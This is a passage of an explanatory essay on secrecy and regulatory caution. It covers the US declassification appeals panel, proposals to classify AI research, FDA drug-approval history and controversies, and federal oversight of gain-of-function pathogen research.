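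Selection also works in the other direction, because agencies release most of what people ask them to review, so the easy cases seldom reach the panel. In 2004 agencies opened 74% of the pages in full and withheld 5% entirely. In the cases the panel heard, the agency's final answer was usually too strict by the government's own standards. Estimating needless secrecy overall would require people outside the originating agency to review a random sample of classified documents.

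The panel's main weakness is delay. About 1,200 appeals were waiting in 2024. That year it received 34 new ones, decided 14 and closed 44 without a ruling. At that rate, clearing the queue would take 50 years. Some documents released in August 2026 came from appeal 2008-026. More than half the queue exists because agencies missed their own deadlines, according to ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026). An agency that doesn't answer can therefore keep a document secret for years without having to justify the secrecy.

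New procedures issued that month are meant to address this. The panel will look for cases that can settle many others, and will vote on sending undecided requests back to the agencies while its staff track their progress. Agencies must show that they have written the panel's rulings into their classification guides, and ISOO's inspectors will check. These updates could matter more than the releases, because a corrected guide changes thousands of derivative decisions. Returning cases to the agencies that ignored them is less promising, unless those agencies start to face consequences for delay.

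The panel's rulings bind the whole government, and an agency can appeal only to the president. The panel's independence also depends on the president. In 2003 George W. Bush gave the intelligence agencies a veto over its decisions, and Obama's order removed that veto, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The panel does not always favour openness. In 2026 it kept a 1963 telegram secret to protect human intelligence and upheld two CIA refusals to say whether certain records existed.

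Software may shorten the first stage of review. By June 2024 the State Department had used AI to help review 450,000 diplomatic cables. But a model trained on past reviewers' decisions would probably reproduce their caution and make it easier to apply.

### The case for secrecy

Some secrets plainly prevent harm. An enemy who learns an informant's name can kill the informant, and one who learns that its code has been broken will change it. But the benefits of secrecy are hard to demonstrate. A leak makes headlines and sometimes gets people killed, while nobody can point to the attack that a secret prevented, and the agency often cannot describe it without revealing the secret.

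Mark and Scher cite one of the few cases of secrecy that historians can study from both sides. In 1940 physicists in the United States found that pure graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian émigré physicist, urged them not to publish the result, and they held it back. German scientists made similar measurements, got the wrong answer and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Publication might have corrected their mistake. Some historians doubt that the secrecy mattered so much, because German army researchers had evidence that purer graphite would work and thought it too expensive.

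At most, the graphite case supports a narrow kind of secrecy. The scientists withheld a few specific results, knew exactly whom they feared and expected the information to lose its importance after the war. That does little to justify classifying millions of documents by default. Excessive classification can also weaken the protection of important secrets, since people who see trivial papers marked Secret stop taking the mark seriously.

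The absence of visible harm after a disclosure is also weak evidence that it was harmless. No country is publicly known to have built a hydrogen bomb using Morland's article, but a country that had would not disclose it. Critics and defenders of secrecy both have to argue about events that outsiders could not expect to observe.

### Proposals to classify AI research

Mark and Scher, who work at two organisations concerned with the risks of advanced AI, consider whether Congress could extend the nuclear approach to AI. They examine a scheme that would let agencies classify dangerous research, even from private laboratories or universities. They reason that a method for building a dangerous system might spread as a published paper long before anyone released the system itself. They conclude that no existing law gives an agency this power, so Congress would have to grant it.

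The First Amendment would be the main obstacle to stopping the publication of AI research. An order forbidding publication in advance is a *prior restraint*, which American courts presume unconstitutional. When the Supreme Court allowed newspapers to print the Pentagon Papers, Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the government must show that disclosure would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people. The papers were classified, but that was not enough to block publication. Even if the government classified AI research, it would still have to persuade a judge each time it tried to stop someone from publishing it.

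Judge Warren knew what hydrogen bombs could do because the government had tested them. Mark and Scher wrote in 2025 that AI's dangers had not been comparably demonstrated, and they found no clear precedent for restraining speech because of a speculative danger, even an existential one. A narrow rule, such as a ban on publishing a tested method for removing a model's safeguards against designing weapons, would be more likely to survive a court challenge than a general rule covering research that makes models more capable.

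The government would probably find it easier to control the release of models than the publication of algorithms. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect the algorithms that researchers write and discuss, but not a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, because people do not use weights to exchange ideas. Even if courts did treat a licensing scheme for models as a restraint on speech, the scheme could survive if it had clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a judge, and put the burden of proof on the government. Classification offers outsiders few of these protections, as the appeals queue shows.

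Secrecy would be harder to enforce for AI than it was for nuclear weapons. A bomb needs uranium or plutonium, which few people can get, whereas a useful AI technique may need only computers that are already on sale. A leak would be hard to reverse, and researchers abroad could find the same result independently, as civilian cryptographers did.

The Washington Times (2026) reported that a presidential order of June 2026 called for a classified process to measure AI models' cyber capabilities. If Congress went further and classified AI research, officials would need AI companies to help write the classification guides, because much of the expertise is there. A company that helped could urge the government to classify a rival's discovery but not its own, and the rival might not be allowed to see the reasons.

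## Drug approval at the US Food and Drug Administration

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a medicine in the United States. Critics often say that the FDA, like the officials who classify documents, refuses too much because nobody blames it for refusing. But the FDA bases its decisions on clinical trials, and researchers have used the results to estimate how cautious it should be.

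### How a drug reaches the market

A company first tests a new substance in the laboratory and on animals, then asks the FDA for permission to test it on people. Small trials look for dangerous side effects and a workable dose. In larger trials, researchers usually assign patients at random to receive either the drug or a comparison, which may be a placebo or an existing treatment, to find out whether the drug works. The company submits its results to the FDA, whose physicians, statisticians and chemists check them. The agency may consult a committee of outside advisers, whose votes are not binding. The FDA then either approves the drug and the wording of its label or tells the company what is missing.

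In 1962 Congress began requiring companies to prove that their drugs work. Before then a company had to show only that its drug was safe, and it could start selling after 60 days unless the FDA objected. The law changed after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had blocked the American application because she thought the testing was inadequate. Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis* reports that more than 2.5 million tablets still reached American doctors as an experimental drug, and that women who took them gave birth to ten babies with deformities.

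The 1962 law required "adequate and well-controlled investigations". One company, Parke-Davis, submitted 430 pages for a new drug in 1958 and about 72,000 for the anaesthetic ketamine in 1968.

### Visible and invisible victims

The family of a patient harmed by an approved drug can sue or testify before Congress, while the family of a patient who dies before an effective drug is approved may never learn that it existed.

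In 1974, FDA commissioner Alexander Schmidt told Congress that it had held so many hearings to criticise the agency's approvals that the agency had not tried to count them, but that he could not find a single hearing into its failure to approve a drug. An official who reads that record learns that delaying a drug is unlikely to draw criticism from Congress.

This imbalance of blame shrinks when patients organise. In 1988 AIDS activists demonstrated outside the FDA's headquarters, and in the following years the agency created faster routes to approval for drugs against deadly diseases. Those activists knew which drugs they were waiting for, but nobody can demonstrate for a drug that a company never developed because the trials would have cost too much.

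### Peltzman's estimate and its critics

Sam Peltzman tried to measure both kinds of loss in 1973, three years before he formalised Stigler's theory. Companies introduced about 42 new chemical compounds a year as medicines between 1951 and 1962, but only 16 a year between 1963 and 1970. Peltzman estimated how many they should have introduced given the growing demand for drugs, and attributed the shortfall to the 1962 law.

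He also estimated the law's benefit. If doctors had been buying useless drugs before 1962, he reasoned, sales of a new drug should have dropped as they learned from experience. He found little decline over four years and concluded that doctors had wasted little money. He estimated that the law saved about $100 million a year in spending on ineffective drugs. He also estimated that it cost $300–400 million a year through fewer new drugs and less information, and $50 million through weaker competition, for a net loss of $250–350 million a year.

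FDA officials replied that the decline in new drugs had begun before 1962, although Peltzman's model allowed for earlier trends. They also said that the number of important new drugs had held steady, but the officials themselves had decided which drugs were important. A better objection is that Peltzman inferred a drug's value from what doctors bought, and doctors got much of their information from manufacturers. If doctors kept prescribing a useless drug for years, his method would count it as valuable. An economist who studied the question for the government concluded that the evidence could not settle whether the 1962 law had helped or hurt patients overall.

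William Wardell, a pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, avoided this problem by comparing particular drugs. Britain approved more new drugs than the United States between 1962 and 1971, and Wardell judged that the benefits clearly exceeded the extra side effects. In 1973 the FDA told senators that Americans lacked no valuable drug, but a year later the head of its drug bureau conceded that some foreign drugs would be improvements. The agency approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972, and FDA staff told Seidman that one deeply suspicious official had been able to block them.

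But the FDA's suspicion kept out a dangerous drug along with the useful ones. Peltzman had mentioned the heart drug practolol to the senators as missing from the American market. It turned out to damage the eyes and abdominal lining of some British patients, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s.

The FDA's attempt to speed up drug approval looked like capture to many in Congress. Managers reassigned reviewers who took an adversarial view of drug companies, and 11 agency scientists complained in 1974 that their superiors harassed them when they questioned a drug. A government investigation confirmed in 1977 that managers had used improper and sometimes unlawful methods to sideline these reviewers, but found that the industry had not directed the managers. The managers, appointed under President Nixon, sincerely thought that the reviewers were obstructing useful drugs.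 Although the industry got what it wanted, this would not count as industry capture under Carpenter and Moss's test.

### An agency guarding its reputation

Daniel Carpenter, who later helped devise that test, offers a rival to the theory that the FDA is simply too cautious. In *Reputation and Power* (2010), he argues that the agency's reputation is the main source of its power and also limits how it can use that power. Companies obey the FDA and doctors trust its approvals because they believe it is competent and protects the public, so officials avoid decisions that would damage this belief.

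This account, like Peltzman's, predicts caution after a disaster such as thalidomide. It also predicts speed when delay threatens the agency's standing, as delay did during the AIDS epidemic. Carpenter told Pharmaceutical Executive that capture cannot explain most of the FDA's history because drug companies and the American Medical Association strongly opposed many of its new powers. He added that an agency bent on overreach would not have been so flexible about drugs for HIV and cancer.

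*Drug Kingpin*, a review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology, praises the history but finds the book less insightful about what motivates regulators, and argues that they decide defensively. The two views are more similar than they sound. Concern for reputation is a good motive when outsiders can see the agency's mistakes, because the easiest way to look careful is to be careful. But an FDA that cared only about its reputation would neglect patients who do not know what they are missing, because the mistakes that harm them are invisible.

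*Protection without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004) presents a mathematical model in which large firms can receive better treatment from a regulator that no producer has captured. Faster approvals for big companies would therefore not prove selective access on their own.

### How sure the FDA should be

Drug trials generally use one standard of proof for every disease. A result counts as positive if a useless drug would do that well by luck no more than 2.5% of the time. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) asked which percentage would do patients the least harm. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) set out the arithmetic in an earlier version with the same title.

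They measure harm on a scale from 0 (perfect health) to 1 (death). Approving a useless drug harms each patient by 0.07, an estimate of the average burden of side effects from medical treatment in the United States. Refusing an effective drug harms each patient by *s*, the burden of the disease under existing treatment. They put *s* at 0.71 for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, and at 0.05 for prostate cancer, which many patients survive for years.

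Let *q* be the probability, once the trial is over, that the drug does not work. Approval does less expected harm than refusal when 0.07 × *q* is less than *s* × (1 − *q*), that is, when

*q* < *s* / (*s* + 0.07).

This limit is about 91% for pancreatic cancer and about 42% for prostate cancer. The FDA should therefore approve a pancreatic cancer drug even if it is probably useless, because a dying patient loses little by trying it and may gain a great deal.

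The next step is to find the trial result that corresponds to each limit. Montazerhodjat and Lo assume that a drug entering its final trial has a 50% chance of working. They summarise the result as a score that averages 0 for a useless drug and *d* for an effective one, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The pass mark with the lowest expected cost is then

*d*/2 + ln(0.07/*s*)/*d*.

A trial with more patients has a larger *d*, so it separates good drugs from bad ones more clearly, but it also delays the good ones. Montazerhodjat and Lo chose the trial size that best balanced accuracy against delay. For pancreatic cancer, that was 1,027 patients in each group, which makes *d* about 2.8 and the pass mark about 0.6, compared with the conventional 1.96. A useless drug would beat the 0.6 mark by luck about 28% of the time. For prostate cancer, with 2,414 patients in each group, the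 pass mark is about 2.25, and a useless drug would beat it 1.2% of the time.

| Disease | Burden per patient (*s*) | Patients in each group | Best chance of passing a useless drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 1,845 | 5.1% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 2,387 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% |

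The 2019 version gives ranges of 23.9–27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2–1.5% for prostate cancer.

*A Deadly Caution* (2015), published by the free-market foundation FEE, cites the analysis as evidence that the FDA is far too conservative and fills an "invisible graveyard" with patients. Although the conventional standard was too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases studied, it was too lenient for the other five, which include diabetes and breast cancer and affect tens of millions of Americans.

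The figure for pancreatic cancer also depends on a generous assumption. It sets the harm of refusing an effective drug at 0.71, as if the drug would remove the whole burden of the disease, and few cancer drugs come close. If a drug removed a tenth of the burden, the harm of refusing it would be about 0.07. The analysis includes a lung infection with that burden and a similar number of patients, for which the best threshold is only 4.5%. A threshold that let through more than a quarter of useless drugs would also encourage companies to test more of them. The general conclusion that the standard of proof should vary with the disease is much more robust than the 28% figure.

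The FDA already relaxes its standards for deadly diseases, for example by accepting smaller trials or indirect measures of benefit, but it seldom states the trade-off in numbers. In January 2026 it issued draft guidance on Bayesian trials, which combine new results with earlier evidence. *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, notes with some disappointment that the first method the FDA proposes for judging whether such a trial has succeeded is still to limit how often ineffective drugs pass.

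### Industry fees and deadlines

By the late 1980s, both drug companies and patients were complaining about slow reviews, and the FDA said it needed more staff. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies would pay fees to fund more reviewers. In return, the FDA would aim to finish 90% of its reviews within 12 months for a standard drug and six for a "priority" drug that promised a major improvement. A revision in 1997 cut the standard period to ten months. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

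A company now pays more than $4 million to submit an application with new clinical data. In 2024, industry fees supplied a little under half of the FDA's budget and about two-thirds of its spending on human drugs. Congress has to renew the law every five years, next in 2027, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates its targets with the companies that pay the fees.

Opponents warned from the start that the fees would make the agency too dependent on drug companies, as Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) recounts. A company owes the same fee whether the FDA approves or refuses its drug, and either decision meets the deadline. The danger lies in the penalty for lateness. If the FDA missed its targets, it could lose tens of millions of dollars for staff and the failure would be obvious at once, while a hurried approval might cause no visible trouble for years.

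Carpenter looked for such trouble with Jerry Avorn, a professor of medicine at Harvard, and Evan Zucker, a medical student. Their 2008 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* used the approval times of new drugs reviewed between 1950 and 2004. After 1992, approvals bunched in the weeks before the deadline. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a black-box warning, the FDA's most serious. If 2% of the other drugs were withdrawn, for example, about 10% of those approved near a deadline would be. The withdrawal estimate was very uncertain because few drugs are ever withdrawn, and its 95% confidence interval ran from 1.3 to 27.8.

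FDA officials disputed the data and the method in a letter to the journal. Difficult drugs may take longer to review, so the deadline could coincide with safety problems without causing them. A larger study by Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, partly addressed this possibility. It found similar results for 337 drugs: those approved just before a deadline had 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal and 3.3 times the odds of a black-box warning. The pattern also held when the researchers compared these drugs with drugs approved after equally long reviews in the years before deadlines existed. They suspected that reviewers ran out of time for the last stage, when the FDA and the company settle the label's warnings.

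FDA economists Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, reported clear errors in the 2012 data and omitted factors that could explain the result. After they corrected both, the link between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. They worked for the agency being criticized, but they made specific claims that others could check. The deadlines clearly changed when the FDA approves drugs, but it is unresolved whether they made approved drugs more dangerous. Even if they did, the added harm might be smaller than the benefit of getting good drugs to patients more than a year sooner.

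### The OxyContin label

In December 1995 the FDA approved OxyContin, a slow-release form of the opioid oxycodone made by Purdue Pharma. According to the label, delayed absorption "is believed to reduce the abuse liability" of the drug. Purdue had run no trials to test this. Users soon found that they could crush a tablet to get the whole dose at once. The label already included a warning to patients about this effect.

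Purdue's sales staff told doctors that OxyContin was less addictive than other opioids, and annual sales rose from $48 million in 1996 to about $1.1 billion in 2000. The drug's label said that its delayed absorption was believed to reduce the risk of abuse. In 2001 the FDA removed that sentence and added a black-box warning. A Purdue company pleaded guilty in 2007 to misleading doctors about the risk of addiction and abuse, and the company and three executives paid about $635 million.

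Curtis Wright led the FDA's medical review of Purdue Pharma's OxyContin. According to a 2006 memo by federal prosecutors, Purdue employees took a room near Wright's office and spent several days helping to write review documents. Wright left the FDA after the approval, worked briefly for another company and joined Purdue in 1998, with first-year pay of nearly $400,000.

The job makes it reasonable to suspect a favour, but nobody has shown that Purdue offered it before Wright finished the review. FDA officials later gave another explanation, that they had seen little abuse of an older slow-release morphine tablet and expected the same of OxyContin. Wright's superiors also accepted the label. Purdue's help with the review documents is more troubling than the job because it came before the decision and let the company shape the assessment of its own drug, much as TEPCO did when it supplied text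 for Japan's blackout guideline.

The FDA may have been right to approve OxyContin for severe pain. Its clearer error was approving an untested claim in the drug's label, which let sales staff quote the company's hope as an official finding. Congress had required evidence for such claims since 1962, so the FDA could have rejected this one under existing law.

### Aducanumab

Biogen designed aducanumab to clear amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. In March 2019 it stopped two large, nearly identical trials because an early analysis predicted failure. After more data came in, one trial showed that patients on the high dose declined 22% more slowly than those on a placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. The other trial showed no benefit. About a third of the patients on the high dose had brain swelling, usually without symptoms.

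The FDA presented the results to its outside advisers in November 2020. One adviser voted that the successful trial, viewed alone, gave strong evidence that the drug worked, eight voted that it did not, and two were uncertain. Ten voted that the FDA could not treat that trial as the main evidence of effectiveness, and one was uncertain. The agency's own statisticians were also unconvinced.

On 7 June 2021 the FDA approved the drug anyway, on different grounds. It used a procedure called accelerated approval, which lets it rely on an indirect measure that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, provided that the company later confirms the benefit. The measure was the drug's removal of amyloid, although the FDA had told the advisers that it was not using amyloid that way. Three of the advisers resigned. Biogen priced the drug at $56,000 a year and halved the price six months later. Medicare,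 the public insurer for older Americans, decided to pay for the drug only for patients in clinical trials.

Two committees of the House of Representatives reported in December 2022 that the approval process for Biogen's Alzheimer's drug was "rife with irregularities". FDA staff and Biogen held at least 115 meetings, calls and substantial email exchanges in the year from July 2019, and investigators found another 66 calls and exchanges that the agency had not properly recorded. The FDA and Biogen also wrote a joint briefing document for the agency's advisers, who received no separate account from the FDA. The agency reviewed the drug for ordinary approval for nine months, then switched to the accelerated procedure within about three weeks. It initially approved the drug for everyone with Alzheimer's, although Biogen had tested it only on people in the early stages.

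The FDA answered that it had based its decision on the data and that frequent contact with companies is part of its job. Patient groups had pressed hard for approval of a drug for a disease with almost no treatments. The decision analysis above supports a looser standard than usual for Alzheimer's, about 5%, but that does not account for the second trial, which found no benefit. Later evidence partly supported the FDA's decision. Two other drugs that remove amyloid, lecanemab and donanemab, modestly slowed decline in large trials, and the agency gave them ordinary approval in 2023 and 2024.

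Those results came too late to justify a decision made in 2021. They also do not excuse the joint document, because advisers could not help the FDA resist a company's interpretation when the company had helped write their briefing. Biogen announced in January 2024 that it would stop selling aducanumab and end the trial meant to confirm its benefit, so that trial will never show whether the drug worked. The company said it was moving its resources to other Alzheimer's treatments and had no new safety concerns.

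### Priority vouchers and a change of leaders

In June 2025 the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, announced that companies whose products served national priorities could receive a voucher for a decision in one or two months, much faster than usual. According to *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026), there were five priorities, each voucher applied to one product, and the holder could not sell it. The FDA would review data as they arrived, talk to the company more often and put the application before a multidisciplinary council. The agency awarded 22 vouchers.

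Makary argued that applications spend much of the usual ten months moving between offices. He held that specialists could decide sooner, without lowering the standard, if they met as a team, as hospital doctors do to discuss a cancer patient. The FDA could also take longer if the data were incomplete. If the time saved really was idle, patients would get good drugs months sooner at little risk.

Peter Stein, a former head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the timetable almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to *DIA*, a report from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society. The timetable implied that reviewers had been wasting most of the time they took. The research on deadlines also suggests that reviewers with weeks instead of months may have little time to settle a label's warnings, though nobody has yet measured how these drugs turned out.

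The choice of companies is harder to defend than the speed. Affordability was one of the priorities, and in November 2025 Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk each received a voucher for an obesity drug on the day the White House announced that they had agreed to lower their prices. Cheaper drugs benefit the public, and a voucher promised a quick decision, not a favourable one. But a company's place in the queue then depended partly on its dealings with the administration, which have nothing to do with whether its drug is safe. Congress had created the FDA's earlier voucher schemes and set their conditions by statute, whereas this one rested on the commissioner's authority.

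Barrie (2026), in *FDA puts commissioner’s priority voucher framework on ice*, reported that experts consistently questioned how the FDA chose which companies received priority vouchers. Drug companies had doubts too, and asked for clearer information about the pilot, according to RAPS's *Industry groups press FDA for transparency, next steps for CNPV program*. Unless the FDA published its reasons for refusals as well as awards, a rejected company could not tell whether it had lost on merit.

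The agency's leadership was also unstable. Five people ran its drug centre during 2025. Makary left in May 2026, and the FDA has awarded no vouchers since. In November the trade press reported that the agency had shelved the scheme, although the health department said the pilot was continuing. Blum and Rubin (2026), in *Political interference threatens drug safety standards*, argued in August that politics was undermining the agency's work. The voucher scheme supports part of that complaint, but its dependence on one commissioner also made it easy for the next leaders to drop. The FDA has since named permanent heads for three of its product centres, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*.

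Another of Makary's policies may have ended at the same time. In July 2025 the FDA began publishing its letters refusing to approve drugs. Until then, usually only the companies had described these letters publicly, and a 2015 study by FDA staff found that their announcements left out most of the agency's reasons. Liu (2026), in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*, reports that publication seems to have stopped. Outsiders need the letters to find false refusals, because the letters show what evidence the FDA had and why the agency considered it insufficient.

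## Oversight of research on dangerous pathogens

The agency that funds an experiment on dangerous viruses or bacteria has usually also judged whether it is too dangerous to do, whereas the FDA judges drugs that other people pay to develop. In the United States, the funding agency is most often the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research and part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS).

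The dispute is about *gain-of-function* research, in which scientists give an organism a new or stronger trait. Much of it is harmless, but a small part makes a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease, so that researchers can learn which natural strains to watch for. An accident or theft at a laboratory doing this work could start the kind of epidemic the researchers hope to prevent.

NIH has a dual mandate to promote research and oversee its risks, as the Atomic Energy Commission once did for reactors. An NIH official who sends a project for extra review delays work that the agency wants done. The outside scientists who understand the risks best often have a stake in the decision too, as dentists on a dental board do, because they depend on the same grants or hope to do similar experiments. AI developers that judge the danger of their own models face a conflict similar to NIH's.

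### The bird flu papers

In 2011, Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*. Their teams had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the roughly 600 people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. HHS had helped pay for the research.

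The government consulted the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the main findings but leave out details that could help someone misuse them. It also wanted a secure way to give those details to people with a legitimate need, such as health officials facing an outbreak. Officials later concluded that they could not create such a system quickly, if at all, so the compromise failed.

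Kawaoka and Fouchier revised their papers after a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012, and the board met again in private on 29 and 30 March. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and a 12-to-6 vote to publish Fouchier's after some scientific corrections. The majority thought the revised papers would not enable anyone to misuse the work in the near term. They had also seen new evidence that the results could help countries monitor wild viruses, and they feared that other governments would accuse the United States of hoarding health information. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper could directly help someone make a dangerous virus, and that most of the benefits would come slowly.

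Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist at the University of Minnesota, was one of the six. In a letter that soon leaked, he told NIH that its staff had chosen an agenda and speakers "designed to produce the outcome that occurred". *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012), published by the news service of his own research centre, CIDRAP, gives the details. The experts who told the board how easily others could repeat the experiments did the same kind of research themselves. Osterholm also complained that nobody from front-line bird flu surveillance had spoken and that the classified security briefing was nearly useless. He thought officials wanted a way out of an awkward position but did not accuse them of a sinister motive.

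Amy Patterson, the NIH official through whom the board reported to the government, rejected the charge. According to CIDRAP's *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012), Patterson had sent members the draft agenda eight days before the meeting and could find no comments from Osterholm. She pointed out that officials from the US agriculture department and the World Health Organization had covered surveillance, and that many members had found the briefing thorough. She replied to the concern about the experts' conflict of interest only by saying that the board's own members were impartial specialists.

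The reversal is weak evidence of capture. The board was judging revised papers with new information, and Osterholm himself voted to publish Kawaoka's paper. But NIH arranged the meeting and had an interest in the research, so even a fair agenda would have looked suspect to the losing side. The board noted that officials should look for such dangers early in a project, because the experiment is already done by the time a paper is ready.

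### The pause and the 2017 framework

Two accidents in 2014 made people doubt laboratory safety, though neither involved gain-of-function research. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent live anthrax to another laboratory, believing it was dead, and FDA researchers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a cold room. That October the Obama administration paused federal funding for gain-of-function work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses.

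NIH still decided which projects the pause covered. *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, an article by the campaign group U.S. Right to Know, describes one such decision. NIH managers flagged experiments that the non-profit EcoHealth Alliance planned with the Wuhan Institute of Virology, and an internal committee helped decide that the pause did not apply. The group reads the emails as showing that the reviewers relied largely on EcoHealth's own assurances and the institute's reputation. This criticism concerns how NIH applied its rule and does not establish where COVID-19 came from, which remains in dispute.

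In 2017 HHS replaced the pause with a review framework. Funding agencies had to refer any proposal "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen, meaning one that had been made more transmissible or more virulent and was likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent. A department panel then weighed the risks and benefits and gave the agency a non-binding recommendation.

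The panel had reviewed three proposals by January 2023, all from NIH, according to The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says*. Either NIH received very few dangerous proposals or it seldom referred them. An outsider could have found out which only by seeing the proposals that NIH had considered but not referred.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) that HHS had never defined "reasonably anticipated", which is one reason to suspect too few referrals. In a hypothetical case, ten proposals each have a 20% chance of producing a pathogen that meets the definition. An official who takes the phrase to mean "more likely than not" will refer none of them, even though there is an 89% chance that at least one will produce such a pathogen.

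GAO compared the framework with five elements of effective oversight that it also uses for nuclear safety, and found that the framework did not fully meet them. One element is independence, which requires the overseer to be separate from the bodies it oversees. GAO recommended that HHS define the phrase and tell the public more about who conducts the reviews and how. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendations, and by December 2025 it had not carried out either one.

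The biosecurity board reached a similar conclusion in January 2023, the same month as GAO's report. NSABB (2023) warned that the definition's focus on pathogens that were both highly transmissible and highly virulent could cause agencies to overlook research on others with enhanced pandemic potential. COVID-19 had shown that a virus can kill millions while killing only a small fraction of those it infects. The board also wanted scientists and universities to have a formal role in identifying risky work. Its members came largely from the life sciences, so its warning shows that expert advisers do not always protect their field from stricter rules.

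### The 2024 policy and the 2025 order

In May 2024, the Biden administration published a new policy that required special review of more pathogen experiments, though funding agencies would still decide which experiments qualified. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported that the rules were narrower than a proposal from the year before. In an article by Zimmer and Mueller (2024), the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who had long wanted tighter control, gave the policy an A minus but was disappointed by how little the public would learn about the risky projects.

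The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an order telling agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and the White House science office to write a replacement policy within 120 days. The office missed that deadline by more than ten months.

In July 2025 NIH suspended 40 projects under the order. According to *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research* (Britschgi, 2025), an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, people who wanted tighter rules disliked the list of suspended projects as much as people who feared such rules did. The list included bacterial and fungal projects that posed little danger to the public, but hardly any work on viruses. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University and a strong critic of gain-of-function research,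 alleged that NIH's virology officials had nullified the order by not reporting their own projects.

Reardon reported in *Science* a year later that about half of the 40 projects concerned tuberculosis. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it, so scientists do not usually expect it to cause a sudden epidemic. Some of the others studied antibodies and did not use a pathogen directly.

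If Ebright is right that dozens of bird flu and coronavirus projects continued, NIH wrongly approved some projects and wrongly refused others, much as Tennessee's licensing boards did. Excessive caution alone would not explain this, because an overly cautious agency would have stopped the riskiest projects before any safer ones. The list alone is not enough to tell whether officials shielded their own field, as Ebright alleges, or struggled with a vague definition.

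### The policy of July 2026

The replacement is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). It bans federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the research could have "significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes include making a pathogen spread more easily, changing which species it infects and recreating an extinct one. The policy covers every biological agent, while earlier rules focused on particular lists or on pathogens that might cause a pandemic. It also bans funding for life sciences research in countries of concern. It does not ban purely computational work unless a country or other entity of concern takes part.

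Scientists must state in writing whether a proposal could fall under the ban. If it might, the scientist and a committee at the university assess the risks and plan changes to keep the work within the rules. A single independent body then reviews the proposal, normally within 90 days, and advises the funding agency. NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, has argued that funders will no longer be able to evaluate their own work.

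The new policy is a real improvement on the 2017 framework. The new body must name its members, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest and publish its recommendations every year. It may also audit a random sample of up to 25% of the statements declaring that a project needs no review, which could catch cases that nobody referred. But its independence is limited because the funding agencies set it up and still make the final decision. The White House must also approve each agency's plan for carrying out the policy, which gives politicians more influence over the details.

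Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who reviewed drafts for NIH until it let him go in August 2025, told Britschgi that officials had argued over how much the public would see and whether agencies could bypass review on national security grounds. The final policy still requires review for urgent security projects, but on a faster schedule, within 30 days.

The definitions remain loose. One of the seven outcomes is a pathogen's resistance to a useful treatment, but drug developers routinely study how easily microbes become resistant to a new medicine. Whether such a study is banned depends on how bad its consequences could be, and a footnote says reviewers should also weigh any contribution to medical countermeasures. The policy says it does not prohibit the development of essential medical products, but a scientist planning an early experiment may not know whether it will lead to one.

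A scientist who fails to recognise and report banned research can lose federal funding for up to five years, while one who reports a harmless project may lose a few months. Careful scientists will probably report too much when they are unsure, or choose another subject. Under the 2017 framework, officials had an incentive to refer too few projects, because a referral delayed the project and the framework set no comparable penalty for failing to make one.

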